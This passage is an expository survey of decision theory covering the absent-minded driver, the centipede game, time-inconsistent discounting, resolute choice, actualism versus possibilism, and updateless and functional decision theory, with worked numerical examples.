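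Gallow argues that CDT goes wrong if the conditionals it relies on backtrack. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and an agent is certain how the universe began. Bet A pays $10 if it began that way and nothing if it didn't. Bet B pays $1 if it began that way and $11 if it didn't. She should take A. But suppose she thinks the universe would have begun differently if she had chosen differently. Then if she takes A, she thinks B would have won her $11, and if she takes B, she thinks A would have won her nothing. B looks better either way, so CDT recommends it. Gallow concludes that we need an account of causal counterfactuals on which neither the past nor the laws of nature would have been different.

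The driver without a coin faces the same ambiguity when he considers leaving. If he reads the supposition causally, he still believes he may have passed an exit, and leaving looks worth 2. If he backtracks, leaving implies that he is at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0.

The assumptions about the driver differ in how much of the trip they allow to change:

| Assumption | Choice at an earlier exit | Choice at a later exit | Reading it needs |
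|---|---|---|---|
| Only this act changes | As planned | As planned | Causal |
| A new rule holds from here on | As planned | Changes | Causal, if the act puts a lasting rule in place |
| The choice is the same at both exits | Changes | Changes | Backtracking, or a conditional probability |

Aumann and his colleagues need only the causal reading, since their driver supposes a change in his act at this exit alone.

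It is harder to justify assuming a new rule from here on when there is no card to rewrite. The driver might argue, "If I left here, it would be because my reasoning favoured leaving, so I would leave at the next exit too." He infers his reasoning from the act and a later act from that reasoning. But if he has already passed an exit, the same reasoning was available there, and he would have left the road before he got here. He needs a reason to let the supposition change his later choice but not his earlier one. He would have one if a new thought had just occurred to him and he expected to remember it, or if his act itself changed what he would do later.

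A driver who follows EDT can let both choices change without claiming that the past would have been different. He asks what to expect given that he does leave, and his leaving is evidence about the reasoning he uses at both exits. EDT needs only this ordinary conditional, "if I do". Jackson thinks the person on the roof mistakenly treats such a conditional as though it were "if I were to". Supposing that a fixed procedure returned an output it does not return is a separate matter.

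### A key that replaces the program

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of a driver with a program, even a causal reasoner must let his later choice change with his current one. Once the program has returned its result, he can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program with one that will automatically continue with probability p* at this intersection and any later one.

Suppose the program returns the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3, and the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing N then has the same value as adopting a new rule for the rest of the trip. If p* is 1/3, N is worth 1 at the first exit and 3 at the second, so he again expects 9/5 from the new rule and 8/5 from the plan.

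A driver who held his choice at the second exit fixed at 2/3 would make a causal mistake, because typing N at the first exit changes what he does at the second. He would value N at only 2/3 if he is at the first exit, and at 8/5 overall, so he would see no difference in value between the keys. An agent who follows CDT has to count the effect of his current choice on his later one, while keeping fixed how he got to where he is.

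Nor is the temptation peculiar to p* = 1/3, since N looks better than Y for every p* between 0 and 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein say that, intuitively, a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is. The only program for which Y is always consistent with maximising expected payoff is the one that returns their time-consistent strategy, which continues with probability 4/9. (Their reply prints 5/9, which is that strategy's probability of leaving.)

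The intuition in favour of always typing Y is weaker than it looks, because the keys change the problem. In the bar, the driver chose the best rule for someone with no means of putting a lasting change into effect on the road. Let y be the probability that he types Y whenever he faces the question, and keep p* at 1/3. If he types N at the first exit, the trip is worth 1. If he types Y there, he goes on with probability 2/3 to the second exit, where he expects 2 from Y and 3 from N, or 3 − y on average. His expected payoff per trip is therefore

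(1 − y) + y × ⅔(3 − y) = 1 + y − ⅔y².

Always typing Y gives 4/3 and always typing N gives 1. The best policy is to type Y with probability 3/4, which gives 11/8, slightly more than he could get without the keys. The new program works as a small external memory, because a rule he installs at the first exit is still running at the second.

The comparison of 9/5 with 8/5 is thus correct for a driver who is certain to type Y at every other opportunity, and it shows that he could do better by typing N occasionally. It does not justify typing N every time. If the driver can randomise between the keys and plans from the start to do so, he will find both equally good on the road, at 5/3, and will have no reason to depart from his plan. If he can't randomise, he is back in the position of the driver without a coin, for whom Y is the better policy but N looks better whenever he expects to type Y.

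The driver's choice also depends on what he infers from wanting to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a proposal by Halpern under which an agent who reviews his strategy believes he is at the first node in the information set. Typing N can then never be worth more than the 4/3 he expects from Y, so he has no reason to change the plan. One possible rationale they suggest is that an agent who wants to change his plan would have changed it at the first opportunity, so this must be the first. But they ask why he shouldn't also infer something from wanting to keep the plan. In that case he may well have kept it once already, and he could be at the second exit.

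### When others remember the deviation

A remembered deviation can affect later choices by serving as evidence about the person who made it. Game theorists have argued about such evidence mainly through the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. In a short version, Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first turn | 1 | 0 |
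| Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At her second turn, Ann would stop, because 3 is more than 2. Bob would foresee this and stop at his turn, taking 2 instead of 1. Ann foresees that, so she stops at once and gets 1, although both would do better if they passed at least twice.

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that players follow backward induction in games of this kind if their rationality is common knowledge, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under his definition, a player is rational only if their choice at every turn, even one never reached, is rational given what they know before the game begins. Bob knows at that stage that Ann would stop at her second turn, so he would stop at his. If Ann passed at her first turn,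 rationality would not be common knowledge, and Aumann does not claim to describe what would happen then. He also regards common knowledge of rationality as an ideal that real players seldom meet.

Ken Binmore objected to setting this case aside so easily. Ann stops because of what she thinks Bob would do if she passed, so the argument needs an account of how he would react to a move that a rational Ann supposedly never makes. Seeing her pass would give him some evidence that she does not reason by backward induction. If he then assigns probability w to her passing again, passing is worth 4w + (1 − w) to him and stopping is worth 2, so he should pass if w is above 1/3. And if Ann thinks the chance that he will pass is above 1/3, she should pass at her first turn, since she can then stop at her second and take 3. A perfectly rational Ann could therefore have a reason to make the supposedly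 irrational move.

Stalnaker stresses that deliberation involves reasoning about situations the agent knows will never arise, and about how her acts might affect what others believe. His objection to the backward-induction argument separates a causal claim from a claim about belief, which are easily confused. The causal claim is that passing now would not make Ann irrational later, and she would still stop at her second turn. The claim about belief is that if Bob learned that Ann had passed, he might conclude that she would pass again. Both can be true, since Bob might not expect Ann to stop at her second turn even if she would, and he acts on what he believes.

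The point is clearer when the players want the same thing. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if she passes and Bob stops, 0 if both pass and Ann then stops, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, they should pass throughout. But suppose Bob is sure that Ann will stop at once, and would put the chance of her passing again below 1/3 if she surprised him by passing. He would then expect less than 1 from passing, so he would stop. If Ann knows this, she does best to stop at once. Each does what is best given their beliefs, and each is right that the other is rational, yet they miss the 3 that both want. To rule this out, we have to assume that Bob would still trust Ann's later judgment after she surprised him.

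Standard game theory often makes such an assumption. Battigalli points out that sequential equilibrium, a common solution concept for games with several stages, treats every unexpected move as the result of independent mistakes. On that view, Ann's pass in the centipede game was a slip, so Bob learns nothing from it about her second turn, and she will still choose as planned. But if she passed because of a lasting habit or a flaw in her reasoning, she will probably pass again. If she passed on purpose, to make Bob doubt her and pass too, she will stop once he has passed.

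To predict what someone will do after a deviation, we need to know why they deviated, but a game tree records only the moves. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with Binmore that the right way to proceed will remain unclear until theorists have "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players". Bob has to guess Ann's reasons from a single move. But if one person played both parts in the game where their interests coincide, she would normally remember why she had passed, so she would have much less reason to stop at the second turn.

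## Later choices as predictions or as options

A person who acts alone and remembers everything doesn't have the driver's problem of forgetting or Bob's problem of guessing at Ann's reasons, but she still has to decide how to regard her later choices. She can forecast them as facts about the future, much as she would the weather, or treat them as things she can settle now. The distinction matters if she expects to want something different by the time she makes a later choice.

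Suppose a saver has an account that opens on a fixed day. She can withdraw 6 that day or 10 the day after. She values a reward by dividing its amount by one plus the delay in days. On opening day, the 6 is worth 6 and the 10 is worth 10/2 = 5, so she wants the 6. But the day before, the 6 was worth 6/2 = 3 and the 10 was worth 10/3, or about 3.33, so she planned to wait. Her preference switches half a day before the account opens, although she learns nothing new.

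Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to the way people discount the future. For the saver, a day's delay starting now halves a reward's value, but one starting tomorrow cuts it by only a third. Strotz showed that, in his model, an agent is sure to keep her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that every extra day removes the same fraction of the value. If that fraction were 30 per cent, the 10 would be worth 7 on opening day and the saver would wait as planned.

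### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Now suppose that the day before, the bank offers to buy the account from her for 3.2, which she can spend immediately. Her answer depends on what she assumes about the next day.

| Way of choosing | The day before | Opening day | Value as judged the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the offer, expecting to wait | Withdraws 6 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Sells, expecting not to wait | Has no account | 3.2 |
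| Resolute | Declines the offer and resolves to wait | Waits for the 10 | 3.33 |

A naive agent assumes that she will keep to whatever plan looks best now. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. They wrongly predict their own later choices, and if they remember how their earlier plans turned out, they have less and less excuse for doing so.

A sophisticated agent forecasts her later choice and, in Strotz's terms, looks for the best plan among those she will actually follow. She may also restrict her later choice. The day before opening, the saver would pay up to a third of a unit for a rule that forbids early withdrawals. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought uncertainty about their future wants and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often.

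Economists usually model sophistication with the multiselves approach, as a game among one person's successive selves. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) instead defines it by how a single person ranks whole decision trees in advance. By this definition, the saver is sophisticated if she gives her account no extra value for the 10 she won't take. She values it no more highly than an account that pays 6 on opening day and then closes, even though she would pay more for one that pays only the 10.

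His examples also show that plan and choice can conflict without impatience. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent judges a bet by its lowest expected payoff across the possible mixtures. She can take a safe option with an expected payoff of at least 1/2, or a bet that pays 1 if a drawn ball is green. If the ball isn't green, she is told so and then chooses whether to bet 1 on amber or on blue. Beforehand, she likes the plan to choose blue best, because blue and green together make up 60 of the 90 balls. But once she learns that the ball isn't green, she prefers amber, since there might be no blue balls. The plan to choose amber has a guaranteed expected payoff of only 1/3, so a sophisticated agent takes the safe option. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, remarks that the technical parts of Strotz's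 article deal largely with one special case, an agent who overvalues consumption in the near future.

McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even if another act looks better when the time comes. The saver's case shows why this is attractive, since selling the account is worse for her than waiting by the standards of both days. The day before opening day, waiting is worth 3.33 to her and selling is worth 3.2. On opening day, the prospect of 10 is worth 5 to her, and the 3.2 is already spent. A sophisticated saver understands this but still sells, because she can't rely on herself to wait.

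Strotz thought it irrational to obey a plan merely because it was the best one at an earlier date. On opening day, the saver can have something worth 6 or something worth 5, and nothing she did yesterday changes those values. McClennen and David Gauthier answer that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating best serves her concerns, even if that sometimes means not choosing the best act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) tests this answer on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you keep the money whether or not you drink it. You may not arrange any penalty for failing to drink. If you expect to see no point in drinking once you have the money, it is hard to form the intention.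 A resolute agent can form it, and by Gauthier's and McClennen's standard she should then drink. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the standard.

Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. He thinks a rational planner should consider how she will see matters at the end of the plan, and so should usually resist changes she will later regret. This gives someone tempted to stop saving for retirement a reason to continue. It gives little reason to drink the toxin, because a person who has the million and doesn't drink has nothing to regret. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that temptation calls for resoluteness. If you are browsing the web when you should be writing a memo, you need to stop early enough to write it, but not at a moment you fixed beforehand. Similarly, a saver with many accounts may do well enough if she waits often, without a rule about when.

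Resolving to wait is not enough to make someone resolute. If the saver resolves to wait and then withdraws the 6, she has done just what the naive agent does. Before she turns down the bank's offer, she needs to know whether she will keep her resolution. Sophisticated and resolute agents can both forecast their later choices correctly, but only for the resolute agent does the earlier plan help determine the later choice.

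### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers argue about the same question, often using the case of Professor Procrastinate. The best-known version is in Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). The professor is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. If he declines, somebody else will write a passable one. He is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept.

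Actualists say no, because accepting would in fact lead to a worse outcome than declining. Possibilists say yes, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) stresses that the two sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether he should take his later failure into account, as he would a colleague's unreliability.

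Actualists hold that what Procrastinate would do later affects what he ought to do now. This seems right when a lot depends on the outcome, since a reader is waiting for the review and will not get it if he agrees to write it. But Procrastinate would be the cause of his own failure, and the premise lets him escape a duty by being the sort of person who wouldn't carry it out. Critics make the point with a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet the actualist has to say that he ought to kill one person today.

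Possibilists assume that only what Procrastinate could do matters. But if he follows their verdict and accepts the invitation, he brings about the worst result, however bad that is. A friend who knows him well would surely advise him to decline. Fred Feldman replies that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on his turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists also distinguish what Procrastinate ought to do from what he ought to do *given* that he won't write the review. In doing so they concede much of what the actualist wanted, because someone about to answer an invitation needs to know which "ought" to follow.

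Jackson and Pargetter accept both verdicts. Procrastinate ought to decline rather than accept, but among the longer courses of action, he ought to accept and write. These duties seem to conflict, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it if he accepted, so he would have had no duty to decline. A drawback is that a duty to accept and write no longer implies a duty to accept. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) points out that evaluating an option and selecting the set of options to compare are separate problems, and that Jackson and Pargetter's actualism answers the first.

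Holly Smith, who published the original version of the Procrastinate story in 1978, suggested a more direct test of whether a later choice is an option now. An agent has the ability now to do something later if he would do it if he now wanted to. If Procrastinate would write the review if he decided today to write it, then he can settle today whether it gets written. If he would fail whatever he decided today, his later failure is something to predict, even though he will be free to write when the time comes. Most actualists use roughly this kind of ability to decide which courses of action count as options. The test separates two versions of the story that the usual telling does not distinguish, and it explains why people's reactions to the case vary so much.

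All this assumes that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for those who think freedom requires an open future. Suppose there is only a chance w that he will write the review if he accepts. Accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If he weighs the outcomes by their chances, accepting is worth 10w, so he should accept if w is above 1/2. To apply this rule, he needs a probability for his own later act.

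The same structure arises without any moral duty. Christopher Woodard imagines a woman with a mild fear of flying who would gain most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but who would not board if she bought one. It seems foolish for her to buy it. A sophisticated agent would reason this way, and actualism extends the reasoning to duties. Possibilism differs slightly from resolute choice, which requires an agent who will follow through. A possibilist can say that Procrastinate ought to accept while predicting that he won't write.

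### Can a deliberating agent predict herself?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent cannot have probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Their view applies only to the present choice, so the saver may still estimate before opening day how likely she is to withdraw the 6 that day.

One argument is that bets, which decision theorists commonly use to measure belief, can fail to measure an agent's beliefs about her own choices, because a bet can change what she chooses. Suppose the account has just opened, and somebody offers the saver a ticket that pays 2 on the spot if she waits. Without the ticket she would take the 6. With it, waiting is worth 5 + 2 = 7, so she should be willing to pay up to 1 for the ticket. Paying up to 1 for a ticket that pays 2 would normally mean that she gives waiting a probability of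 1/2. But she is certain that she will wait if she buys the ticket and take the 6 if she doesn't, and she would pay 1 because waiting with the ticket is worth 1 more than taking the 6.

A second argument is that if she is sure she will choose rationally and has worked out that taking the 6 is rational, she must give waiting a probability of 0. It is then hard to see in what sense she is still choosing between two options.

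The first argument shows only that some bets measure such beliefs poorly; the beliefs may still exist. A friend who knows the saver may put her chance of waiting at one in ten, and it would be strange if the saver, with the same evidence and more, could have no opinion. James Joyce allows agents to have such opinions and says that they are unusual because the agent can make them true by deciding. She can therefore hold them while still regarding the question as open. The second argument is more serious for EDT, which needs probabilities conditional on each act. Under the ordinary definition, a conditional probability is undefined if the act has probability 0. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, avoid this by requiring the agent's model of the world to give each of the agent's actions a positive probability, even though the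 agent follows a fixed rule.

The ban is a problem for the driver, because he needs q, the probability that he continues at the other exit, to work out how likely he is to be at each exit. If he is certain that he chooses the same way at both, a probability for that choice is also a probability for this one. He could avoid the ban only by treating the two choices as unrelated, and whether they are unrelated is the question at issue. The saver doesn't need a probability for her other choice to work out where she is, because she always knows what day it is. But if she can settle tomorrow's choice today, that choice is part of what she is deliberating about, and Levi's objection to predicting it applies.

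### One choice as evidence about the rest

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation by treating a present choice as evidence about similar later choices. Someone who thinks "if I give in now, I'll always give in" compares two series of rewards instead of two single rewards.

Suppose the saver has five accounts, one opening today and the others at intervals of five days. On each, she can withdraw 6 on opening day or 10 a day later. Dividing each amount by one plus its delay gives its value to her today:

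| Account opens | Value of 6 on opening day | Value of 10 a day later | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.000 | 5.000 | −1.000 |
| In 5 days | 1.000 | 1.429 | 0.429 |
| In 10 days | 0.545 | 0.833 | 0.288 |
| In 15 days | 0.375 | 0.588 | 0.213 |
| In 20 days | 0.286 | 0.455 | 0.169 |
| Total | 8.206 | 8.305 | 0.099 |

She prefers the 6 when she considers today's choice alone, but prefers to wait when she considers all five choices together, by about 8.30 to 8.21. With only four choices, taking the small rewards still comes out ahead, 7.92 to 7.85. Her preference reverses because she is impatient only about today's account and already prefers to wait on the other four. If she can get the gains from waiting on those four only by waiting today as well, they outweigh today's loss.

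The comparison omits the plan she likes best, which is to take the 6 today and wait on the other four accounts. That plan is worth about 9.30 to her. Strotz thought good resolutions usually take this form, with people putting off austerity until next month or after the weekend. In five days, though, she will again prefer to make one last exception. Bundling therefore gives the saver a reason to wait today only if she believes she can't make an exception now and keep to the rule afterwards.

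Her reason for believing that is often causal. She remembers what she did, and if she gives in today, she may lose confidence in herself and give in more easily next time. An agent who follows CDT will take that effect into account. The driver has no such reason, since he forgets each exit after passing it.

Suppose that today's choice has no influence on the later ones. Under CDT, she should then take the 6. Under EDT, the answer depends on how strong a sign today's choice is of the later ones. Let d be her probability of waiting on each later account given that she waits today, minus that probability given that she doesn't. The four later accounts have a total advantage of 1.099, so waiting today is better if 1.099 × d exceeds 1, which requires d to exceed 0.91. Lewis's two prisoners needed a difference of only 0.001. With ten accounts at the same intervals, the saver needs about 0.61,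 so a longer series lowers the threshold, though it is still high.

Her good memory makes so large a difference unlikely. If she has already faced twenty such accounts and waited on half of them, one more choice is little evidence of how she will treat the next. She can also tell the occasions apart, so she can persuade herself that today is special because it is her birthday. The driver cannot remember earlier choices or tell the occasions apart. So the evidential case for bundling is strongest for someone who knows little about herself and finds every occasion alike. The better argument for bundling in the saver's case is that she can adopt a rule for all five accounts and keep to it. That argument relies on her being resolute and does not require today's act to be evidence of anything.

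The *Dynamic Choice* entry also describes Robert Nozick's proposal that a person may let an act take on the value of what it symbolises. Someone may refuse an extra helping because it symbolises overeating in general, whether or not eating it would cause or predict more overeating. This can be a useful habit of mind, but it does not show that the later helpings depend on this one.

### The next action or the whole policy

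Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent should treat as evidence when it has a series of choices ahead. In their model, the world has a hidden state that may influence both what the agent does and what it later observes. An EDT agent learns about the hidden state from its action, while a CDT agent does not, because it treats the action as an intervention. An agent with several actions ahead can apply EDT in two ways, by conditioning only on its next action or on its whole policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might meet.

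An example with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats illustrates the difference between treating a later choice as a prediction and as an option. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't go to the doctor, it may come across a kitten that it would enjoy stroking. Because stroking the kitten is evidence of infection, an evidential agent will leave it alone.

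A numerical example shows how the two forms differ. Suppose half of all agents have the parasite, half meet a kitten whether or not they are infected, and those who meet one stroke it 80 per cent of the time if infected and 20 per cent if healthy. An agent that conditions on its whole policy supposes that it would not stroke a kitten if it met one. An infected agent acts in line with that policy with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a healthy agent with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The agent therefore lowers its probability of infection from 1/2 to 0.6/1.5 = 2/5 before it has met any kitten. An agent that conditions only on its next action stays at 1/2 for now, assuming that a visit to the doctor is not itself a sign of infection.

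In Everitt and colleagues' version of the case, the agent that conditions on its next action sees the doctor, and the one that conditions on its policy doesn't. The second agent treats a later act in its policy as good news, even though it may never get the chance to perform that act. An agent that follows CDT sees the doctor and would also stroke the kitten. Everitt and colleagues prove that a CDT agent chooses the same way whether it intervenes on its next action or on its whole policy, because intervening on a later act gives no evidence about earlier events.

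When the saver conditions on her whole policy, she uses it as evidence about the world. This does not give her the power to carry it out, so she still can't treat her five choices as one. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still find best at each later step. This rules out, for instance, a plan to do something bizarre if it rains in order to make rain less likely, since the agent would not do it once it was raining. They also give the agent a fixed lifetime and no discounting, so the saver's kind of reversal can't arise. With her way of discounting, the same requirement would exclude "always wait" unless waiting still looked best to her on each opening day.

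Their agents therefore forecast their later choices much as sophisticated agents do. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent that follows CDT expects to take both boxes without the contract, so it signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. If the predictor is accurate, the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. Both evidential agents know they will take only the closed box, so they have no use for the contract.

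In another variant, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. Here, evidential agents are the ones that distrust their later choices. After seeing the contents, they would take both boxes, because their choice would no longer be evidence about the money. They therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free. An agent that could settle its later choice in advance, as updateless choice proposes, would have no reason to refuse.

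## Choosing the output of one's decision procedure

In acausal decision theories, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. That output applies wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure, so the agent can settle several choices at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory shortly afterwards, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later presented functional decision theory to an academic audience. The driver who works out his answer afresh at each exit is a simple case for all three theories, because the same procedure runs at both exits.

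### One output in several places

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, says an agent should choose as if it controlled the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation happens. He argues for this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state of each machine at the start. According to a standard causal diagram, she should then learn nothing about one display from seeing the other. But if she hasn't done the multiplication and learns that the Mars display shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus display shows it too, because both machines calculate the same product. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the unknown result, with an arrow to each display.

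He treats decisions in the same way. An agent who follows CDT imagines an outside intervention that sets her act and leaves everything before it unchanged. An agent who follows timeless decision theory imagines setting the result of her calculation instead, and carries the change through to every act and prediction that depends on it.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies the idea to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. The predictor's model of the agent runs something like the agent's own decision procedure. If the agent's procedure returns "take one box", the model very probably returned it too, so that output has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The output "take both" has an expected value of only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

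An agent who follows EDT gets the same two figures. The theories give different answers in the smoking lesion problem, which supposes that smoking is harmless. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, an agent who follows EDT would value smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, as in Newcomb's problem, and would refrain. But the lesion does not run or model anyone's reasoning, so an agent who follows functional decision theory assigns the same chance of cancer to both outputs and smokes.

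To show that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering an agent who follows CDT a binding commitment in each. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor makes the forecast, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would see no benefit in committing not to smoke. So even a causal reasoner has a reason to treat the predictor and the lesion differently, although this does not show that she should take one box once the predictor has made the forecast.

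### The driver as a program

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing everything it remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which calls S at certain points. By choosing Y, the agent settles what happens wherever the world program runs S, or another routine that always returns the same outputs as S, on input X. The agent picks the output whose consequences it likes best. Dai supposes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies probabilities when the agent cannot work out these consequences, but he leaves open how that would work.

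*The Absent-Minded Driver* writes the driver's trip as a program that makes up to two calls to S. The program first calls S with a random input i. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise the program calls S again with a new random input j, and the payoff is 4 if S returns "exit" and 1 if it doesn't. S has to return whatever maximizes the average payoff over all values of i and j.

Suppose each random input is the roll of a die, which gives 36 equally likely pairs of rolls. S has to settle how many of the six numbers lead to an exit:

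| Numbers that lead to an exit | Pairs paying 0 | Pairs paying 4 | Pairs paying 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36 | 1.00 |
| One | 6 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Two | 12 | 8 | 16 | 1.33 |
| Three | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1.25 |
| Four | 24 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Five | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Six | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The best strategy is to exit on two numbers, a third of the possible inputs. This is the planning-optimal strategy of continuing with probability 2/3, worth 4/3. If the driver has no die, Dai drops i and j from the program. S can then return only "exit", worth 0, or "continue", worth 1, so the driver continues.

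The single-choice test of Aumann and his colleagues also gives 2/3, but by different steps. In that test, the driver holds his choice at the other exit fixed, relies on a belief about where he is, and keeps to 2/3 because no other choice at this exit looks better. With the program, he varies his choice at both exits together, without considering where he is, and picks 2/3 because it beats every other rule. In the problem with three exits, three strategies pass the test, but the program returns only the best one.

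Dai finds the test more complicated and less reliable than recomputing the plan. He suggests that Aumann and his colleagues may have left out recomputation because it was too obvious to publish, or because they were asking what is rational for people, whereas he has in mind an AI that could adopt any decision theory. He also guesses that they were trying to solve one puzzle without seeing the related ones.

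He also guesses that recomputing the plan seems to ignore something that ought to matter, the probability of being at each exit. A commenter on the post agrees that a theory with no use for that probability is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. But the driver doesn't need the probability to choose, because the program already specifies how often it calls S. For example, the passenger who is offered lottery tickets can work out that buying at every intersection earns him money on an average trip, without forming any belief about where he is. He would still need such a belief to answer someone who asked which intersection he was at.

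### Choosing a whole rule

The die also shows why an agent can't always settle its output for one input at a time. Suppose the driver has rolled a three. If no other number leads him to exit, exiting on a three raises his average payoff from 1 to 1.25. If two other numbers already lead him to exit, exiting on a three lowers it from 1.33 to 1.25, so he has to decide about all six numbers together.

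Dai's original version of updateless decision theory works one input at a time, and in 2010 he found a case where this goes wrong. Omega, the powerful being who poses the problems in this literature, tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and picks A or B without communicating with the other. If they pick differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

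Suppose you are copy 1 and want to know what your picking A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also picks A, then by symmetry your picking B would imply that copy 2 picks B, and you get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 picks B, then by symmetry your picking B would imply that copy 2 picks A. You get $10 either way, so you might as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A, and then both of you get nothing. The theory links calls that have the same input, but here the copies have different inputs, "1" and "2".

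Dai's remedy is to choose the whole map from inputs to outputs. There are four maps in this example, and the two that give different letters to the two copies are worth $10 each. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the general formula. For each map f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world programs, M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. It finds the best map, f\*, before it looks at its input. Then it reads the input X and returns f\*(X).

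Two maps tie for best in the copying example, so the copies also have to break the tie in the same way. They will if both run the same program and it takes the first of the best maps in some fixed order. A fixed order would also help the agent in Halpern and Pass's symmetrical game, who has forgotten which of two equally good plans he adopted. If he always takes the first one in that order, he can recover his plan by working it out again.

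Some readers thought the remedy unnecessary, since people would naturally pair 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai answered that he wanted a procedure that would handle the puzzle without a special trick, and that he had never meant it to be hard for a person. A natural pairing is also harder to find if Omega labels the copies with a spade and a club. Dai's remedy works only for agents with the same program and the same aims, and he had no comparable answer for agents that differ in either.

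Choosing a whole map from inputs to actions helps several of the agents who got stuck when they changed one choice at a time. The forgetful shooter compares "left, left" with "right, right" and takes the better pair. The driver whose radio plays a waltz near one exit and a tango near the other can do as well as Gilboa's two separate agents. If the two orders are equally likely, continuing on a waltz and leaving on a tango has an expected payoff of 2, and a driver who chooses the whole map will find this rule. He reasons the same way at both exits but acts differently because he hears different tunes. He would miss the rule if he assumed, as a driver who follows EDT might, that he must choose the same probability of leaving whichever tune he hears.

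### Recomputing the plan after learning something

One reader in the debate over Dai's post accepted that the driver could recompute his plan when all his decision points lie in one information set, but doubted that this would work more generally. In the reader's example, the driver reaches a junction before the exits, where a billboard shows today's menu at his favourite restaurant. If it advertises chile, he wants to turn right and eat there, and if it advertises enchiladas, he wants to turn left and look for pizza. Each road then has two exits. All four look alike and clouds hide the sun, so he can't tell which way he is heading. The reader claimed that once the driver has learned something and acted on it, he should stop using a recomputed plan and apply the single-choice test.

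He did not work the example out, but simple payoffs are enough to test the claim. Let the two menus be equally likely, and let the road to the right have the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1. The road to the left pays 2 at its first exit and nothing further on, and a wrong turn at the billboard pays nothing. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the plan is worth

½(4p − 3p²) + ½ × 2(1 − p) = 1 + p − 1.5p²,

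which is highest at p = 1/3. The single-choice test also gives 1/3. It had to approve this plan, since it approves every planning-optimal strategy at any information set the agent reaches. So the new information does not set the two methods against each other here.

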